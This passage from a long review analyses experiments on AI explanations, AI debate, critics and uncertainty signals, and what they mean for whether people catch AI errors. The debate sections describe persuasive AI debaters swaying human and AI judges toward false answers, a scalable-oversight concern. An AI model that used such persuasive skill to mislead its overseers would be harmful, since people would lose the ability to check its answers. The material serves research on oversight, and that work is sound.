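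The table hints at a different benefit of two-sided explanations. People were more ready to accept answers when they read one-sided explanations or full traces, but not two-sided explanations. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people with two-sided explanations also accepted less, but that might have been because they never saw the AI's verdict. Here everyone saw the AI's answer, so the argument against it is a more likely cause.

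Whether it helps for people to accept fewer answers depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with other AIs, they would be more accurate with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones only when the AI was right less than about 64% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would judge 66% of answers correctly with two-sided explanations, 71% with one-sided ones and 72% with full traces.

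### People who knew the answer and people who didn't

Before they saw the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. This table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| What people saw | Said they knew the answer | Thought they might solve it with more time | Said they couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
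| Answer and one-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Answer and two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Answer and full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation, as we would expect if they could check the AI's answer themselves. People who thought they might solve the problem did best with two-sided explanations, though only by two or three points over full traces and one-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations help most when people aren't confident. But among people who couldn't solve the problem, those who read full traces were slightly more accurate than those who read two-sided explanations, and a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong.

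People who thought they knew the answer were least accurate, at 61.5%, when they saw two-sided explanations. Some of them may have rejected an answer they knew was right after reading the case against it. But the figure probably comes from very few judgements, since it matches eight correct out of 13, or 16 out of 26. A much larger experiment would be needed to find out whether two-sided explanations harm people who know the subject.

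Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of full traces. This order is nearly the reverse of how much information each kind of text could contain about that process, because DeepSeek R1 found the answers and wrote the traces, while DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards.

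People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found a full trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. They judged 55.8% of the answers correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second. This fits step 2 of the argument, that people judge an answer by how convincing its explanation is. But people may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

### What the case against a right answer contains

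One problem was to evaluate an integral, and the AI gave the right answer, π²/4 − 2. The two-sided explanation supported it with a standard method that uses the symmetry of the integral. The case against it was a list of possible mistakes. For example, if a smaller integral had come out as −1 instead of 1, the answer would have been π²/4 + 2, another of the options.

None of these objections is evidence that the answer is wrong. A reader who noticed that every one began with "if" or "might" could have taken their weakness as a sign that the answer was right. But someone who couldn't follow the mathematics would see two confident passages of similar length and might conclude that the arguments for and against the answer were about equally strong.

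When an answer is wrong, a useful case against it would name the step where the model made its mistake. But the model may be no better at finding the mistake than at solving the problem. If it can't find the mistake, it can still write 250 words about what might have gone wrong, and readers will then see much the same kind of objection whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Contrasts with the answer a person would have given

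Buçinca and colleagues argue that people who ask why an AI chose something usually want to know why it didn't choose what they had in mind. They therefore trained a simple model on laypeople's choices to predict which exercise someone would pick for characters like Natalie. The explanation covered only the differences between that exercise and the AI's recommendation.

The analysis covered 628 people. Each person chose from seven exercises, first for five characters without help, then for 14 with one of the designs, then for five more without help. The AI was right about 71% of the time. The last five choices measured learning, adjusted for how well each person had done on the first five.

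| Kind of help | Correct afterwards, without help | Wrong recommendations accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted answer | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

People learned more from contrasts with a predicted answer than from ordinary one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). While they had the AI's help, they were about equally accurate with either kind of explanation (56% and 58%). People who scored high on a questionnaire about considering opposing views seemed to learn the most.

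But these contrasts did not make people any less likely to accept wrong recommendations. On the characters that the AI got wrong, people with any form of AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI.

The design of the experiment helps explain this. When the researchers made the AI err, it recommended the wrong exercise that their model of laypeople ranked highest, and the explanation compared it with the wrong exercise ranked next. The right exercise was on the list of options but not in the explanation. Someone who followed the comparison perfectly would have judged the AI's exercise the better of the two and chosen it. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if the explanation compared the AI's wrong exercise with the right one.

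Some of the people who answered first did face that situation, because the explanation compared the AI's choice with their own. If they had chosen the right exercise and the AI hadn't, they read why their answer was supposedly worse. In the earlier experiment on meals, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were made to think before accepting the AI's answer. That benefit did not appear in this experiment, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is more persuasive than a general one.

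People who learn more about a subject may catch more of an AI's mistakes later, but this experiment didn't test that. Its final five tasks had no AI, and it measured learning only within a single session.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller proposes a more radical approach in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision aids recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the person considers possible answers, and the AI gives evidence for and against each without having to recommend one. For instance, a doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask which of the patient's results support that diagnosis and which count against it, then ask the same about bronchitis.

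If the AI makes no recommendation, people can't accept a wrong one, but they also lose useful information, because an AI's recommendation is often better than the person's own choice. Miller allows that recommendations may still be best in some settings, such as when people have to make decisions at scale.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built and tested a system of this kind in *Towards the New XAI*. It uses a measure called weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

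weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not the hypothesis) ]

The weight of a piece of evidence is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true, negative if it is more likely when the hypothesis is false, and zero if it is equally likely either way. The weights show a person which facts favour a hypothesis and which count against it. Because they come from a statistical model rather than a writer told to argue both sides, there can be almost no evidence against a hypothesis.

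In their experiments, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this system than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They were also slightly less likely than people who saw a recommendation to follow the AI when it was right. The gain in accuracy suggests that people did more than become warier of the AI.

The approach also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a case study of AI in a clinical setting, notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. It describes evaluative AI as better suited to experts who make important decisions and have time to explore the options. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question usually isn't in that position, and may not know enough to suggest a hypothesis.

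### Early debate experiments

The first tests of debate with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long text argue as convincingly as they could for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Reading one argument for each answer did not help judges who had not read the whole text choose the right answer.

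*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, since debates normally include replies. Judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them. This comparison is demanding but fair because it shows whether the arguments added anything to what judges could work out from the question and the text they had.

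Later experiments had better results but often used a different comparison. Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer and is right half the time. The experts could read a text that the judge could not. According to Carro and colleagues, judges did better with debate.

Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the experts, again with a text hidden from the judge. Judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that with consultancy, judges agreed more often with a stronger model and became less accurate. This is good evidence for the idea behind debate, because extra persuasive skill helped when both sides had it and did harm when it served one randomly chosen side.

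The debaters in experiments of this kind could also quote the hidden text, and the judge could see that the quotations were genuine. A debater with the right answer could therefore often support it with evidence the judge could trust, so part of the benefit may come from that evidence rather than from the contest between debaters. Debate has helped less when the debaters have no hidden text to quote. In that setting, Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used AI judges, found that debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

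### Debates about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as one that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or a single copy that argued for a randomly chosen side. All the copies had reference sources to cite.

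Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was much higher with debate (71.1%) than with a single adviser (55.9%). Among sceptical people, debate's advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The paper also splits the single-adviser sessions by whether the adviser was right. Its figures, added together, show that people ended up agreeing with about 84% of right advice and 63% of wrong advice. They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent (a d′ of about 0.67) but leaned strongly towards accepting advice of either kind (a c of about −0.66). With the same d′ and no such leaning, their accuracy would have been about 63% instead of 60%. The leaning therefore accounts for only about three points of debate's ten-point lead, most of which seems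 to come from better judgement.

However, the comparison favours debate because the single adviser was wrong about half the time. An ordinary chatbot gives its best answer, and on many subjects it is right well over half the time. If people still accepted 84% of right advice and 63% of wrong advice, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would bring their accuracy to the 70.1% they achieved with debate. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring it to 79%.

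So debate is a good choice when the AI might be arguing for either side, the situation its inventors worried about. When the AI is usually right and would otherwise tell people what it thinks, a debate that hides its opinion may leave them with fewer right answers. The sessions also took about 11 minutes per claim, which is too long for most questions people ask a chatbot.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

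Carro and colleagues chose ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. Nobody was allowed to look anything up.

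In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater defending it pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the ban kept it off profitable routes across America. The other debater had to claim that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, and argued that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". Anyone who remembers Concorde will see the problem at once, but the false argument is at least consistent to someone who doesn't.

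Among the 92 people who simply read a debate and answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started at different levels of accuracy, and their final gap could be due to chance, so the final scores are weak evidence that debate is better.

Debates mostly changed the minds of people who had been wrong, while a single adviser arguing for one side changed many minds in both directions. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer (35%), and only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one (11%). After hearing a single adviser, 16 of the 39 who had been wrong switched to the right answer (41%), and 18 of the 41 who had been right switched to the wrong one (44%). The single adviser also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared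 with 58 to 68 for debate.

Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other people or with AI models. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% before any discussion. This larger sample started close to chance, so the gain was probably not just a recovery from an unlucky start. About four in ten people still preferred the false statement after reading a direct rebuttal of it, and discussion afterwards did not measurably improve accuracy.

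### Both sides before a conversation

Recchia and colleagues tried a simpler design that is closer to ordinary chatbot use. They recruited 192 people to answer hard questions with two possible answers, using a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. People knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them read its arguments for each answer before they talked to it freely, and the others only had the conversation.

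Seeing both arguments made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not overall. This can easily happen with a fairly good AI. If it is right three times out of four, a three-point drop in people's accuracy on its right answers cancels a nine-point gain on its wrong ones.

Their second study suggests why it might matter whether people see the other side before or after the AI's answer. People who already had the model's answer and went online to check it became more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Someone who starts with an answer may mainly notice evidence that agrees with it. This is a reason to present the other side before the AI's recommendation, or to leave the recommendation out as Miller suggests, though this study didn't test either.

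### False balance

A two-sided explanation may give both sides equal space even when one is almost certainly right. Journalists call this false balance. A reader who can't judge the arguments may doubt an answer merely because the explanation includes a case against it, although the AI would have written that case whether or not the answer was right.

Two-sided explanations lead people to reject more right answers, and this drawback grows as the AI improves. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted right answers 6.3 percentage points less often and wrong answers 11.1 points less often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, then in every 1,000 answers they would reject about 6 more wrong ones and about 60 more right ones. Two-sided explanations would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong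 answer did more than about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Debate can also persuade judges to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Carro and colleagues repeated their test with AI models as judges, without giving them any false beliefs beforehand. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, chose the true statement 72.3% of the time before the debates but only 47.5% of the time afterwards, while GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. These results may not apply to people.

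One remedy is to argue against an answer only when there is a specific reason to doubt it. Bansal and colleagues tested a partial version of this, adaptive explanations that showed a second side only when the AI was unsure, but it did not improve overall accuracy. Another remedy is to replace the opposing advocate with a critic, a model that looks for mistakes in an answer and can report that it found none. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues explored a version in which a model criticises its own output.

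A critic that can stay silent gives the reader information that a critic required to object can't. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a critic reports a specific mistake in 60% of its wrong answers and falsely reports one in 10% of its right answers. By Bayes' rule, a reported mistake lowers the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 40%, and silence raises it to 90%. If the critic had to object to every answer, the reader would learn nothing from the presence of an objection and would have to judge its quality.

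*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers some evidence that a critic does more than add text. In a preliminary test on programming problems, an AI judge read a second one-sided argument instead of a critic's assessment. The extra argument made no detectable difference with a larger judge and made judgements worse with a smaller one. In the main experiments, as Carro and colleagues summarise them, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

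## Explanations that show the AI's uncertainty

A critic that reports a mistake only when it finds one helps people by singling out some answers for doubt. An AI could do something similar for its own answers by showing how sure it is of each one. Designers have tried four main ways of doing this:

- A number gives the chance that the answer is right, such as "8 times out of 10".
- A verbal hedge puts the doubt into words, such as "I'm not sure, but".
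- Highlighting colours the doubtful words. The colour usually depends on the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote.
- A stated reason for doubt tells the reader why the answer might be wrong. Warren and colleagues' explanations of uncertainty did this by pointing out where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim.

A reader can check a stated reason, for instance by opening the two documents that disagree. But a language model can invent a reason for doubt as easily as a reason for belief. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 explain its answer to a physics question as if it were unsure. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. In its explanation, it wrote that the carts might not be moving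 in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### What a warning is worth

A signal of uncertainty helps people catch errors only to the extent that it separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and marks 20 of the 100 as low confidence, identifying its errors as accurately as the critic in the earlier example did.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
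|---|---|---|
| Marked as low confidence | 8 | 12 |
| Not marked | 72 | 8 |

Someone who rejects every answer marked as uncertain, and no others, catches 12 errors but also rejects 8 right answers and accepts 8 confident wrong ones. They make 84 correct decisions out of 100, compared with 80 if they had accepted everything. They accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5, even if they know nothing about the subject.

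If the AI had marked 20 answers at random, about 4 of them would have been wrong. The same person would reject those 4 wrong answers along with 16 right ones, and make only 68 correct decisions. They would be more cautious, but their d′ would be zero.

Even a good signal gives many false alarms when the AI is usually right. If an AI is right 95% of the time and marks the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the table, then in 1,000 answers it will mark 30 wrong ones and 95 right ones. Rejecting all 125 marked answers would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Checking them would usually make more sense.

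Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of right answers, is a different property. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. For example, an AI that is right 80% of the time and always gives its confidence as 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find its mistakes. An AI that gave 99% for its right answers and 95% for its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but a user who noticed the pattern could tell exactly which answers were wrong.

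Researchers often measure separation by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the AUC equals Φ(d′ / √2), so an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95.

### Better-placed trust without better decisions

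Someone who rejects a wrong answer may still need to find the right one. In the example, the AI is right on 8 of the 20 marked answers, so a person who needs answers to those questions does better by replacing the AI's answers only if they would get more than 40% right themselves.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) encountered this problem before chatbots became common, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. People working alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75%. After making their own prediction, people chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Some were told how often the AI was right in similar cases.

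These confidence scores affected when people trusted the AI. People who saw the scores switched to the AI's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, people switched about equally often regardless of the AI's confidence. But seeing the scores did not make people's final predictions measurably more accurate.

The researchers suggest that the AI was unsure about the same cases that people found hard. When its confidence was high, people had usually made the same prediction already, so they had little to gain by switching. When its confidence was low, people were even less accurate than the AI, so they had no better prediction to use instead. On a question with two possible answers, a well-calibrated AI is always at least 50% sure of the answer it gives, because otherwise it would have given the other one, so people can't gain on average by simply reversing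 its doubtful answers.

In a second experiment, nine more people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, instead of a confidence score. The charts did not make them trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

People may also make poor use of the numbers they see. In the visual-puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw the AI's probability for each option chose the right piece 60.5% of the time. The researchers then calculated that a simple rule would have been right 69.5% of the time on the same data. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was far enough ahead of its second, and otherwise used the student's answer. It corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the students did (31.2%, compared with 37.5%), but it accepted more of the AI's right answers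 (95.0%, compared with 75.8%). The students lost more accuracy by rejecting right answers that had a clear lead than by accepting wrong answers that didn't. Because the researchers devised the rule after the experiment, it might do less well on new puzzles.

### What models know and what people think they know

Chatbots normally don't show a confidence score, so users have to judge from the wording how sure the chatbot is. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can do this. In their first experiment, 122 people read questions with a language model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

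The researchers compared people's estimates with each model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. People never saw these figures. The researchers found two gaps.

The models' internal confidence matched their accuracy much better than people's estimates did, a difference called the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of this overestimate may be reasonable, because people had no way of knowing that the researchers had deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about. The models therefore got only 50% to 63% of the questions right.

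The discrimination gap matters more for catching errors. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.75 for PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o, while people's estimates had AUCs of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. These correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for people. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers through the explanations.

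The researchers suggest two reasons. Training on human ratings may favour explanations that sound convincing, and once a model has written an answer, it is most likely to continue with text that supports that answer.

In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in nine versions. The wording presented the model as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer, and the text was long, short or only a statement of how sure it was. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The wording did not depend on how sure the model really was.

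People were most confident in an answer when the model's wording was "sure", less when it was "somewhat sure" and least when it was "not sure". Long explanations also made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of certainty did. The extra text did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements.

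Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reanalyzed the second experiment, keeping only the cases in which the two happened to match, such as unsure wording when the model's confidence was low. In these cases, both gaps were smaller than with ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that a well-placed hedge can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. However, people using a chatbot whose hedges always matched its confidence might learn to rely on those hedges and respond to them more strongly.

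As in the income experiment, people's own answers did not improve. After seeing the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, people chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

### How well current models know when they are wrong

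The models in that experiment are old, and users of commercial systems often can't see a model's internal probabilities. A more practical question is whether a current model can give a useful figure when asked how sure it is.

The best AI models can estimate how likely their answers are to be right, at least on some kinds of question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

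Each model's score was the average squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always claimed to be 25% sure would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had a minute per question and internet access (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newer models.

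This score combines accuracy, calibration and separation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving every answer 82.7% confidence. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. But a quarter of the questions were unknowable, and it may be easier to recognise such a question than to notice a mistake in an ordinary answer.

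Models can be far too confident on harder problems and still give a useful signal. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry and analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed the unsuitable ones, which left 87. The model had given itself an average chance of 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%).

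The model's confidence somewhat predicted its success, with an AUC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the true AUC could easily be much higher or lower. The model also made these forecasts before it tried each problem, and they may be less accurate than its confidence in a finished answer.

Developers can train models to express uncertainty more accurately. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewards justified confidence and penalises confident mistakes. The trained model gave much lower confidence to its wrong answers and was no less accurate. The paper argues that the model already had the relevant information internally, and that training mainly helped it put it into words.

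Another method is to ask a model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this method, the model's stated confidence, and a combination of the two. The average AUC across models ranged from about 0.63 to 0.94, depending on the task and method. At the bottom of that range, a reader who followed the signal perfectly would still miss many errors. All these methods are likely to miss mistakes that a model makes consistently and with confidence, like the eight unmarked errors in the example.

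### A hedge in front of the answer

Most people will learn of an AI's uncertainty from a phrase in its reply. When they have little other information, small changes to that phrase can greatly affect whether they rely on the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of the time with "I am certain it's".

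A hedge has less effect when a full reply follows it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw replies that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with links to sources, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. People could also search the web.

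One group saw no hedges. In a second group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in a third, half began with a general one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The replies were otherwise the same in all three groups. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether the answer was right.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Both changes were statistically significant. General hedges had smaller effects in the same directions (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy), which could be due to chance. People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, and 92.9% of them searched the web, compared with 19.1% of people who used the AI without hedges.

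The next table separates the AI's right and wrong answers, as the researchers did in an exploratory analysis. For people without AI, it shows how often their answers matched the AI's. The last two columns apply the formulas for d′ and c to the first two. The resulting values are rough because the first two columns are estimates from a statistical model and cover only four right answers and four wrong ones.

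| What people saw | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 | −0.20 |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, replies without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, replies with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| General group, replies without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
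| General group, replies with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within each group, people were less willing to accept replies with hedges but no better at telling which of those replies were right, as we would expect from hedges placed at random. By these figures, adding a first-person hedge to a reply would raise average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time. For a general hedge, the threshold would be about 57%.

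People in the first-person group seem to have judged replies better than people whose AI never hedged, even when the replies had no hedge, though the difference in d′ could be due to chance. Since the hedges contained no information, any real improvement must have come from something else, such as more careful reading or checking. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34.1% of the replies with a hedge and 23.0% of those without one.

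First-person hedges, but not general ones, also made people less willing to use the system, lowering their ratings from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A company might therefore prefer general hedges, even though they do less to prevent mistakes. Most people thought the AI hedged because it had trouble with the question, but a few suspected it was trying to avoid blame, which would be a good reason to ignore the hedge.

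### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Chatbots often display the same warning under every reply. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with two other designs in a preregistered experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose about equal amounts of good and bad advice.

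One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with red highlighting on tokens to which GPT-4o had given a probability below about 37%, and pink on those with a slightly higher probability. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out GPT-4o's recommendation themselves.

The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the advice contradicted a person's first answer. Here d′ and c are calculated from the two percentages and describe how people decided whether to switch.

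| What people saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Advice with highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Later papers sometimes oversimplify these results. *PaperTrail* (2026), for instance, reports that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective, but does not mention that the benefit appeared on only one of the two tasks. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The other two designs did not raise it significantly, and no design did so on the jar task.

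Even that result is fragile, because it comes from only two LSAT questions. The researchers made 12 comparisons of the ratio, including three analyses of the jar estimates, and only this one showed a significant improvement. A disclaimer that appears under every reply can't show which ones are wrong, so it could improve people's judgement only by making them think harder. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore such a disclaimer. In Liao and Sundar's experiment on health advice, a small warning icon did not lower trust.

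The ratio can also rise when people merely become more cautious. If people who saw ordinary advice had kept their d′ of 0.26 but become as reluctant to switch as people who saw highlighting, their ratio would have risen from 1.17 to about 1.26. The ratio with highlighting was 1.35, so much of the apparent improvement could come from caution alone. People also took longer to read advice with highlighting and rated it less accurate and less helpful.

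One problem with highlighting is that uncertainty about which word to use differs from uncertainty about whether a claim is true. A model may give a low probability to "large" because it could equally have written "big", and a high probability to every word of a false claim. People in this experiment learned that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how the researchers had calculated it.

In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty in individual tokens increased people's overall agreement with the AI, apparently without helping them detect errors. People may have assumed they could trust the unmarked words. Another design, which showed uncertainty at a coarser level within the answer, made people less likely to click links or search the web. They seem to have relied on the displayed uncertainty instead of checking the answer.

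Bo and colleagues also found that on the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice (p = 0.02). People therefore couldn't rely on their own doubt to catch mistakes when the AI's warning failed.

### When a hedge improves discrimination

Hedges can help people tell right answers from wrong ones in two ways. If the AI hedges more often when it is wrong, people can judge better just by accepting fewer hedged answers. If hedges are no more common on wrong answers, they can help only by leading people to check, and only if people have evidence or knowledge to check against. Otherwise, hedges just make people accept fewer answers, right and wrong alike.

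Responses to general hedges in the medical experiment give a rough idea of how much better placement could help. With hedges on a random half of replies, people accepted about 89% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If they had responded the same way to hedges placed as in the worked example, on 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, they would have accepted 94% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones. Their d′ would have risen from about 1.0 to 1.3, mostly because fewer right answers would have been hedged.

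Someone who rejected every hedged reply would have accepted only 40% of the wrong answers. People in the experiment accepted more than that because they responded only weakly to the hedges, which was sensible, since the hedges didn't indicate whether an answer was correct. They might respond more strongly to an AI whose hedges had proved reliable, but to learn that, they would have to find out which of its answers were wrong, and chatbot users often never do.

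Explaining why the AI is uncertain might make its answers easier to check, but the evidence for this is weak. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, such explanations did not measurably change which verdicts people accepted, but every participant also had a certainty score and the evidence itself. A fairer test would compare these explanations with a hedge that gives no reason, using an AI that is usually right and participants who have to look for the evidence themselves.
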